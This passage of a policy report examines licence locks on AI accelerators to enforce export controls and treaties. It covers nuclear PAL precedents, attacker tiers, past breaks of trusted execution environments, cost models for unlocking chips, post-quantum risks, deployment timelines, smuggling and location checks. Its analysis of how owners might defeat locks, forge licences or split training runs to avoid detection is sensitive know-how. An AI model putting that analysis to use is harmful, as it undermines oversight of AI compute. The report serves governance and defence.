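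By 2026 some researchers were looking for ways to avoid relying on trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, using equipment that both sides can check. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) also considers devices that intercept traffic between accelerators and their users. Such equipment could go into existing data centres and might reveal a broken agreement, but it would not stop a chip from running. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* favours projects that could be ready within one to five years, through firmware or additions to existing chips. Petrie's embedded blocks fit that preference poorly because they require a new chip design.

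### The precedent of nuclear weapons

The United States has used locks of this kind on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people it is meant to stop, but notes that the original concern was America's allies. In June 1962 the US government ordered PALs for its weapons stationed in Europe, according to Surf Wiki's *Permissive action link*. Export controls face a similar problem, because the seller wants a friendly country to have the hardware but not to use it or pass it on however it likes.

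PALs also developed in the direction chip designers now want to follow. The earliest were little more than locks added to the weapon's controls. One early type used a single four-digit code, according to a government document published by The President and the Bomb. In later types, according to Surf Wiki, the weapon's firing data is encrypted, so the weapon cannot work properly without the code, and some weapons wreck themselves without a nuclear explosion if someone defeats the other protections. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Petrie's blocks likewise tie the lock to something the device needs to work, and FlexHEG's enclosure adds a similar penalty for breaking in.

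The comparison is weaker evidence that such a lock would hold on a chip. Nobody is known to have set off an American weapon without authority, but soldiers also guard the weapons, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the locks. A four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so a thief who could try them all undisturbed would soon find the right one. The government also keeps the details of PALs secret, while FlexHEG's designers want rival states to be able to inspect every part of their mechanism.

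Accelerators also number in the millions, while the American nuclear stockpile peaked at a little over 31,000 weapons. A weapon sits in storage and its lock may never have to open, but an accelerator runs hot day and night and would need new permission throughout its life. A government would immediately search for a stolen weapon, whereas an accelerator's buyer owns it lawfully, can keep it in a private laboratory for years, and can buy more to practise on.

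## Would the lock hold against someone who owns the chip?

No published lock would reliably stop a state that owned the chips and did not mind being caught tampering with them. A good lock could still make smuggling unprofitable if the smuggler had to unlock each chip separately and ruined many in the process.

### What possession changes

Most chip security protects a device's owner from outsiders, such as a thief who wants the contents of a phone, but a licence has to work against the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that components with a good record in ordinary use may do worse in this role, because their designers had other attackers in mind and because breaking them would become much more valuable.

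The owner of a chip can take it to a private laboratory, disconnect it from all networks and spend years trying to break the lock, while the lock's circuits stay as they were when the chip left the factory. A bank attacked over the internet, by contrast, can freeze an account after several wrong passwords, notice the intrusion and repair the flaw while the attack is still going on.

An owner with many chips can also sacrifice some while learning to break the lock. A smuggler with 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each could ruin 100 of them this way and lose only 1 per cent of the stock, or $3 million. Rohlf (2024) thinks a state that can buy large numbers of a device can usually overcome its physical defences. He also expects such a state to target the manufacturer's source code and the engineers' own computers.

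A locked chip loses value as newer models appear, so its owner gains less the longer it takes to break the lock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that this limits the damage from any one flaw. If accelerators last about three years, or buyers upgrade every two, an attacker may find a flaw only after the manufacturer has fixed it in the next model. But most accelerators seem to last well beyond three years, and a flaw found in the third year would let owners unlock every chip of that model still running.

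### Who the attackers are

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by their resources:

- **Commercial firms** want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for mistakes in the firmware or the licence check, and Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware and a root of trust, can in principle deal with them.
- **Well-funded groups outside government**, working in a country that tolerates them, could also attack selected chips physically with equipment already on the market.
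- **States** have specialist laboratories that can examine and alter the circuits of a single chip. Chipmakers need the same methods to find out why chips fail, so a country with an advanced chip industry already has many of the tools and skills.

Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to treat thousands of chips this way. He worries more that a state might tamper with the design, the factory or the packaging to put a hidden weakness into a whole production run. The complexity of modern chips helps hide the security circuits from attackers, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that it also helps hide alterations from defenders.

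CNAS classifies situations by how much the attacker fears discovery. In a "minimally adversarial" situation, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in an "openly adversarial" one, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

An owner's wealth does not always indicate how much it fears discovery. A smuggling ring has much less money than a state, but it has already broken the law and expects no inspections, so it behaves like an open adversary. A state that has signed a treaty may have billions to spend but cheat only if it can hide the evidence. A seal that shows tampering might therefore deter the state but not the smugglers.

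The table sets out what the designers claim for their locks against the two stronger tiers, together with Ansari's criticisms.

| Design | Against a well-funded group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Licences in firmware | Relies on whatever physical protection the chip already has | The same, which is why its designer treats it as a first version |
| CNAS security module | Needs hardware tougher than today's commercial versions | Tamper evidence where inspectors can visit, with tamper-proofing later |
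| Security blocks throughout the chip | Each chip should be a separate job, though Ansari doubts the blocks are big enough to defend themselves | Should stop a $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 chips |
| Sealed enclosure (FlexHEG) | Ansari considers it less exposed than the blocks | A state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, at an unknown cost per chip |

Ansari questions the size of the blocks. Each would have about 40,000 transistors, but makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that defences against physical attack need a good deal of extra circuitry. This seems to be more a problem with the estimate than with the idea. If the defences tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would still account for only 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, although they would also use more power and take longer to design.

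All the claims in the table are predictions. Ansari notes that nobody has tested either the blocks or the FlexHEG design against physical attack. CNAS wants the US government to start by offering a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips.

### The record of earlier locks

Trusted execution environments are the closest thing to a licence check that chipmakers already sell, and their record is poor. Ansari calls the history of Intel's Software Guard Extensions cautionary because researchers repeatedly found new ways to break their protection. He also reports that systematic testing keeps finding flaws in systems built on TrustZone, the version in many Arm-based phones and small devices. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix broke into the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors with less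 than $1,000 of equipment. The attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, reported another flaw in AMD's version, which AMD could fix with an update.

Intel and AMD responded to the October result by saying that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type, which is the industry's usual position. Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, a trade group that promotes these environments, as saying that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope. He also quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

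Excluding this attacker is reasonable for cloud computing, where the chips sit in a guarded building and the company running it has a reputation to lose. It is a serious problem for licensing, because this is the attacker a licence is supposed to stop. Attackers in all three of Ansari's tiers could afford an attack whose equipment costs less than $1,000, so a licence that relied on these environments alone could fail against an ordinary company.

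Nvidia has also tried restricting what buyers do with its chips. In 2021, to keep its gaming cards affordable for gamers, it began selling versions that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. By the following year, freely available software had restored the full speed. Nvidia's opponents were miners looking for a better return, which puts them in Ansari's lowest tier.

This is probably the nearest commercial precedent for RAND's throttle, since the same company slowed a similar product against the wishes of the people who owned it, but the match is inexact. The mining limiter had to recognize a particular kind of calculation and leave games alone, whereas an expired licence would slow everything, so the chip would not need to detect how it was being used. A company trying to steer customers towards other products also has less reason to spend heavily on a lock than a government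 enforcing export controls.

Other protections have lasted much longer. Hardware security modules with the highest government rating have a good reputation, but they are easier to protect than accelerators. A module holds a few keys and gives off little heat, so the maker can wrap it completely in sensors. The keys are also the only thing worth stealing, so erasing them leaves a thief with nothing, which is not true of an accelerator.

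The iPhone's security chip has also held up well against attackers, but iPhone owners, like Apple, mostly want their phones to be secure. They install updates, so Apple can fix a newly discovered flaw on most phones within weeks. Someone who smuggled an AI chip would have no reason to install a fix that locked it again.

Games consoles are a better comparison, because the maker has to defend the machine against the person who bought it. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013 and kept pirated games off it for more than a decade. Its engineers treated the owner as a likely attacker from the start, and Microsoft later gave hobbyists an official way to run their own programs, which removed an innocent motive for breaking in. However, a pirate saves perhaps $60 on each game, while someone who unlocks an accelerator gains a $30,000 chip. The Xbox shows that a mass-produced chip can stay secure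 against its owners for years when the reward is small, but there is no comparable evidence for a reward 500 times larger.

### One chip at a time, or all at once

An attack on a licensing scheme has a one-off cost, for discovering how to do it, and a cost for each chip. Suppose the research costs F, the attacker wants n working chips, each chip costs p to buy and w to work on, and a fraction s of the chips survive the work. The average cost of a working, unlocked chip is then

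C = F/n + (p + w)/s.

In this example, the research costs $10 million and the attacker wants 10,000 chips. All the figures are invented except the $30,000 price used earlier. If the research finds a flaw that opens every chip of that model without physical work, then w is close to zero and s is close to one. Each working chip then costs about $31,000, of which the lock adds $1,000. If instead every chip needs $5,000 of laboratory work and half of them are ruined, each working chip costs $71,000.

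If customers would pay $60,000 for a working chip, a smuggler makes $29,000 on each one in the first case and loses $11,000 in the second. So a lock could end the smuggler's business even if half the chips still work after it is broken.

A state may not care about profit. With $1 billion it could obtain 33,000 working chips if it had a flaw that unlocked every chip, and about 14,000 if it had to unlock them individually. To keep the state below 10,000 working chips, the lock would have to ruin about 65 per cent of the chips the state tried to unlock. Petrie's security blocks are designed to ruin an even larger share.

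Time may limit a state more than money does. If unlocking a chip occupied a specialized machine for a week, one machine would take 192 years to unlock 10,000 chips. Fifty machines would take nearly four years, by which time the chips would be several generations old.

The need for physical work on each chip will deter people from breaking the lock only if that work is slow or likely to destroy the chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting gaming cards for use in AI data centres. Those workshops had no licence check to defeat, but they show that people will set up a production line for routine work when each unit yields a profit.

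Physical protections don't help against a flaw that every chip shares, and Rohlf thinks designers should assume that an adversary will find and use any flaw that exists. Designers can still make flaws harder to find. O'Gara and colleagues suggest protections that check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study them separately. They also suggest mathematical proofs that the most important software behaves correctly, though proving this for every component would probably be infeasible. CNAS's prize would give anyone who finds a flaw a reason to report it before manufacturers have built it into millions of chips.

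### When the cryptography ages

Forging licences is the clearest example of an attack that works on every chip, and mathematicians sometimes find faster ways to do the calculations a forger would need. Software companies respond by switching to another algorithm, but a chip can switch only if its licence check is in firmware. An algorithm built into the circuits stays there for the life of the chip, as does a public key stored in permanent memory. Ansari reports that, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium, replacing an outdated built-in algorithm means replacing the hardware.

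Honest owners would suffer most of the damage. Smugglers would forge whatever licences they needed. The authority could stop issuing licences, but that would shut down only the chips of owners who still applied for them.

One such change has been coming for years, because quantum computers threaten common signatures, including the kind that Petrie's main block design checks. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US standards agency NIST plans to replace vulnerable algorithms with post-quantum ones, which are meant to resist such computers. The plan gives federal bodies until 2031 to change their digital signatures and disallows the vulnerable algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). An accelerator that went on sale in 2029 could easily still be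 running in 2035.

The problem became more urgent in December 2026, for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. On 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there.

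The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, but they said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. After assessing the results Anthropic had reported, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards and urged organizations to speed up the switch to them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the situation are staying quiet. A chip designer therefore cannot tell from the public statements whether a particular licence check is affected.

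Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They can do so because they can change the software, but nobody could replace an affected algorithm built into the circuits of a million accelerators.

A newer algorithm is not automatically safer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic researchers, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working product was affected, but a manufacturer that had already built HAWK into a chip could not have removed it. NIST's finished standards look like a much better choice than a recent proposal, though the chip would have to rely on them for its whole life.

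Designers can keep the algorithm in firmware, but someone could then substitute another, the same risk that applies to the authority's public key. Or they can build in several unrelated algorithms and require a licence to pass all of their checks, as Petrie's mixture of blocks would. The mixture looks considerably more valuable after December 2026, because a single mathematical discovery would not be enough to forge a licence for a chip that used it.

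An authority might not know that someone had found such a weakness. The joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A state that privately discovered a weakness could forge licences for years, and its chips would show no sign of tampering because nobody had altered them.

### Settling for evidence of tampering

Some of the dispute over tamper-proofing versus tamper evidence comes from the meaning of "proof". O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the abilities and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if it stops only some of them. By that definition, the same enclosure could be tamper-proof in a scheme aimed at smugglers but only tamper-resistant in a treaty between great powers.

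Under the standard that Ansari prefers, inspectors could look for traces of an attack by cutting open sample chips, or by comparing the chips in a building with a register of where each one should be. They would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. If inspectors pick 300 at random and always recognize tampering, the chance that they find no tampered chips is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

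Cutting open 300 chips would destroy about $9 million of equipment at each visit, so inspectors would want a test that leaves the chip working. They would also need to visit often enough to catch a training run before it finishes. At the speed used in the earlier licence example, 1,000 unlocked chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so inspections twice a year would probably be enough. With 10,000 unlocked chips, inspectors would need to examine only about 30 chips to have the same chance of finding an unlocked one, but the training run would finish in 29 days.

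Ansari models chip inspection on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has advantages that a chip inspectorate would lack. Border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but a crate of accelerators emits no radiation to detect. The agency's system also took decades to build. Ansari sees no technical obstacle to periodic visits to data centres, but he cites a study of AI auditing that found that the most demanding level of assurance, which includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, is not yet feasible. Tamper evidence also wouldn't reveal a weakness that someone had introduced at the factory, because every chip in the production run would look the same.

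Even so, tamper evidence seems the better standard for data centres that their owners have declared and opened to inspection. CNAS calls it a promising and relatively feasible next step, and expects full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections, only in later generations of chips. Waiting for tamper-proof chips would mean having neither protection for years.

No inspector visits smuggled chips, so the only protection is to make the lock on each chip expensive to open. A state that openly abandons a treaty is a harder case, because inspectors would know at once but could do nothing about the chips it already had. Some physical resistance would still be worth having, even if the state eventually unlocked every chip. If a well-equipped state needed a year to remove the lock from 10,000 chips, other governments would have a year to respond.

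## How long would deployment take, and which chips would escape it?

Firmware could put a fairly weak lock on many existing accelerators within about a year. A tougher lock built into hardware might take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Chipmakers would keep selling unlocked chips until it was ready, and the lock would not restrict those chips.

### How ready the mechanisms are

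Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms in the 2026 survey into four grades adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that engineers use to track an invention from idea to routine use.

| Grade | Readiness levels | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product exists | Export controls, inspections, cloud companies' billing records |
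| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, a register of chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Hardware off-switches, tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Most mechanisms that act inside the chip are not ready. Those that are ready mostly observe chips from outside or regulate their owners. Ansari rates licensing built on today's commercial security features as near-term, but licensing that could withstand a state with the chip in its laboratory still requires R&D.

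Ansari based these grades on published proposals and engineering papers, not on tests of any chip. Each grade reflects the most advanced public work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The grades therefore exclude any secret work at chip companies, and the lack of a published prototype is weak evidence about how hard one would be to build.

### One year or eight

CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, assuming a serious effort by leading chip firms, and expected tamper resistance to be the hardest part. Ansari reports that the same researchers allowed about four more years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If the firms began work at the start of 2027, the first chips with such locks would go on sale between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

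*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* is much more optimistic about firmware. Petrie, who had no access to the chips' internal designs, guessed in 2024 that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that in the best case manufacturers could deploy it within a year. He thought the job was probably simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because a licence check doesn't have to recognize what the chip is computing. The mining limit is better evidence that firmware can be deployed quickly than that it will be hard to bypass, since free software soon undid it.

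The two estimates hardly conflict, because they describe different locks. Petrie also expected tougher hardware to take two to four years.

Unlike new hardware, firmware can reach chips already in use, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require installation by law or make it a condition of easier export permits for future purchases, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Attestation would then show who had complied.

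Deployment would be easier because a few large companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing resources. Some of these companies use AI chips they designed themselves, so Nvidia could not deploy the update alone. Smugglers would ignore the update because they have no warranty to lose and do not apply for permits.

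Governments could also shorten the wait by requiring locks in new chips before deciding whether to use them. CNAS points out that the locks could stay inactive until needed. Older chips without locks would then be gradually replaced in the years before an emergency.

### How quickly locked chips would outnumber the rest

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that from a certain day every new accelerator has a lock and no older one does.

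If shipments have long doubled every year, each year's shipments roughly equal everything sold before. The first year of locked chips therefore matches the entire existing stock, and if no chip retires, half of all chips have locks by the end of that year. More generally, if shipments grow by a factor of g each year, the locked share after n years is

1 − 1/gⁿ.

If shipments are flat and chips last five years, owners replace a fifth of the stock each year. The table adds a third case based on Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

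| Time since locks became standard | Shipments double yearly, no chip retires | Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold yearly, no chip retires | Flat shipments, five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Two years | 75% | 84% | 40% |
| Three years | 87.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Unlocked stock | Never shrinks | Never shrinks | Gone after five years |

A real rollout would start more slowly, because manufacturers sell old and new models side by side. In the doubling case, if only half of the first year's chips had locks, the locked share would be 25 per cent after one year and about 81 per cent after three.

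Fast growth quickly raises the percentage of chips that have locks, but the old chips remain in place. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or as much as that many H100 chips could supply. In a separate report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will add 23 million in 2026. A lock introduced at the start of 2027 would leave roughly 38 million H100-equivalents unlocked, not counting other companies' 2026 chips. At the speed used in the earlier licence example, 1 per cent of that stock working together could perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 18 hours.

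How much this matters depends on the lock's purpose. A government that wants to stop a rival from matching the world's largest training runs should look mainly at the percentage, because those runs keep growing and old chips fall behind. If it wants to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, the size of the unlocked stock matters more. That stock starts to shrink only when chips fail or owners scrap them, and most accelerators seem to last well beyond three years.

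*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* notes that replacing or retrofitting existing chips becomes harder as manufacturers produce more of them. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, spending 18 months developing locks would leave about four times as much of it unlocked as starting immediately, and spending four years would leave about 39 times as much. Growth may well slow before then, but on these figures when locks first go on sale matters more than how quickly they spread afterwards, which is the best argument for starting with weak firmware.

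### Chips and computing outside the scheme

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the existing stock to reach. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Scattered chips used to be little use for training large models because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need far less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest models, but they make a scattered stock of unlocked chips more useful.

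#### Accelerators made in China

A licensing scheme run by the United States and its allies would not cover chips that Chinese firms design and make. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of these firms, to produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. The best of them has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reaches a similar figure even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026. It projects that Huawei's output will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027.

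The gap in coverage looks much larger inside China. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of the year and Huawei shipped 572,000. Huawei and the next four Chinese makers together accounted for 47 per cent of shipments, so a lock on every American chip would have left nearly half of China's new accelerators without one.

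Chinese chips could also meet a government's needs without matching Nvidia's total output. On paper, Huawei's 2026 production equals 88 data centres of 10,000 H100s, and one such data centre could pass the EU's threshold in about a month. In practice the chips would do less, partly because Huawei's software is less mature.

Ansari worries that the chance to require locks is disappearing because it depends on a few countries controlling advanced chipmaking. The survey cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip industry. A lock could have the same effect if it made foreign buyers distrust American chips.

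Epoch AI's forecast suggests that the opportunity will last at least until 2030. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then, because US controls restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking machines and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an accelerator's processor. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. But hardware locks begun in 2027 would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest, so even this forecast leaves a gap of at least two years.

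#### Rented computing

A customer can use a licensed chip without possessing it. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out Chinese customers who rent chips abroad. US rules generally allowed such rentals when the estimate appeared in April 2026, though officials tightened the rules that November. The chip's licence check would not flag these rentals, because the chip sits in an approved data centre and its licence is valid.

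The authority could refuse to renew licences for data centres that do not check their customers' identities. Ansari rates such checks as near-term, and notes that cloud companies already suspend customers who break the rules. A customer could still spread the work among several companies. Ansari cites a RAND calculation in which a training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations might be disguised as 58 separate jobs. To detect this, the companies would have to share customer information, which a lock on the chip does not provide.

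#### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed stock of unlocked chips can train better models each year. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year (an invented rate), the 38 million unlocked H100-equivalents could in three years train models that would take about 300 million today.

The same trend weakens RAND's 1 per cent limit on expired chips. After a little under seven years at that invented rate, a slowed chip could do what a full-speed chip does now. Slowed chips could already do some useful work. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used for the original training. A data centre slowed to 1 per cent could therefore fine-tune a model in less time than it would have needed to train it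 from scratch at full speed.

### When lawful chips stop by accident

A licensed chip stops working without a valid licence, so any interruption to the supply of licences disables lawful owners' chips as well as smugglers'. The published remedies mostly work by delaying the lock or making it less strict.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private keys used to sign licences, nobody could issue new licences. Petrie warns that chips with embedded security blocks would then be permanently disabled, because the manufacturer cannot replace their built-in public key.

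Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Dividing control among several parties helps protect against both loss and theft if a licence needs signatures from most of them but not all. Suppose three regulators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their key. If a licence needs all three signatures, the chance that licensing stops is about 3 per cent. If any two are enough, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent, but a thief then needs to steal two keys instead of three.

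To deal with network outages, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but longer licences make an emergency stop slower.

**Power cuts.** Embedded blocks lose their allowance when the power goes. Owners cannot store spare licences for this, because the authority must issue each licence for a random number that the block generates after it restarts. At the earlier example's rate of 23,000 licences a second, an authority serving nobody else would need about 72 minutes to restart a data centre of 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, or about 12 hours with 10,000 blocks per chip. A regional blackout could stop many data centres at once and cut their network connections too.

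Protections against tampering add to the risk. In the firmware design, a chip might discard the rest of its licence if its meters disagree. Petrie also suggests that embedded blocks could reset their allowance when they detect a sudden change in voltage, which attackers use to make a circuit skip a check. A faulty meter or a disturbance in the electricity supply might trigger these protections even without an attack.

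Staff at air-gapped sites could stockpile firmware licences. With embedded blocks, they would have to carry the chips' new random numbers out and bring licences back in after every power cut, and the chips would stand idle in the meantime. Longer licences would mean fewer routine trips but would not help after a restart.

Petrie's designs make no special provision for hospitals, emergency services or other users for whom a stopped chip could be dangerous. RAND's rule would let chips run at 1 per cent of normal speed, but that would not keep most such services running, since a system that normally answers in two seconds would take more than three minutes. Exempting these users would avoid this danger but make their chips the most attractive to steal.

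None of these remedies would help if the chip destroyed itself when its licence expired. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, a recent accelerator, at roughly $40,000. If a clerical error let the licences lapse in a data centre with 10,000 of them, the owner would lose about $400 million worth of chips. The owner would also have to wait for replacements, because demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

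## What has been proposed, adopted or refused so far?

No known law in any country requires an AI accelerator to disable itself. Of the proposals that have made real progress in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act comes closest, but it is a bill against smuggling, and its recent drafts avoid requiring anything that could switch a chip off. Researchers have proposed treaties that would rely on expiring licences, but no government has publicly committed to one.

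### Tracking, switching off and expiring

Public debate often mixes up three requests. Officials may want to know where a chip is, to be able to switch it off remotely, or to have it switch itself off unless someone renews its licence. A tracked chip works normally wherever it goes. A chip with a remote switch stops only if the command reaches it, so a smuggler can keep it running by keeping it offline. An expiring chip stops when its licence runs out, even if it is offline.

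Governments could combine expiring licences with location checks. An authority might refuse to renew a chip's licence until a check confirmed that the chip was in a permitted country. With geofencing, the chip itself stops working outside an approved area. If tracking is the only measure, a smuggled chip that does not respond to a location check keeps working, and the missing response only gives officials a reason to investigate.

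The most favoured way of checking a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. If a company says its chips are in Singapore but they are really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, no reply can reach a server in Singapore in under 17 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank proposal, therefore describes this method as harder to fake than GPS, although much less precise. It still depends on the chip's private key staying secret, since anyone with a copy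 could reply from somewhere else.

Supporters disagree about how precisely chips can be located. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, puts the precision at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. Tim Fist, a former engineer and the director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters in 2025 to expect only a country-level location. Even a location accurate to 80 kilometres does not always identify the country, because the Malaysian state of Johor, for example, is across a narrow strait from Singapore.

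A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Senator Tim Scott raised a similar concern at a hearing on 3 December 2026, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would all pass a location check if they were where their owners had said they would be.

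*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared signal timing with inspections in person, by mail and by video, with inventory software, and with other electronic ways of locating a chip. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team judged only in-person inspections and signal timing to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise still described the limitations of signal timing as serious, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

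### How many chips are smuggled

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. The Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. If both estimates are right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025, though they may not be comparable.

Any total for smuggled chips is uncertain because researchers have to infer it from known cases. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling remains hidden. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips (an invented number), the total would be 200,000 at 50 per cent and a million at 90 per cent.

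There is better evidence about how the chips travel. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three likely routes, which involve purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

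The US government already tracks some chips with external devices. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. This can expose a smuggling ring, but a tracker in the packaging can't follow the chips once someone has unpacked them.

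### The Chip Security Act

The Act grew out of a plan that included disabling chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had designed chips during his career as a physicist, described the plan in early May 2025 in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Regulators would write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing them from starting up without the required export permit. Foster said that tracking technology was readily available, but that preventing a chip from starting would be more complex.

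Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported accelerators. The bill did not itself require chips to disable themselves, but on a plain reading, Commerce could have used it to make smuggled chips slow down or stop without another vote in Congress. The department would have had to study, among other things, "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If it found any of the mechanisms it studied appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years.

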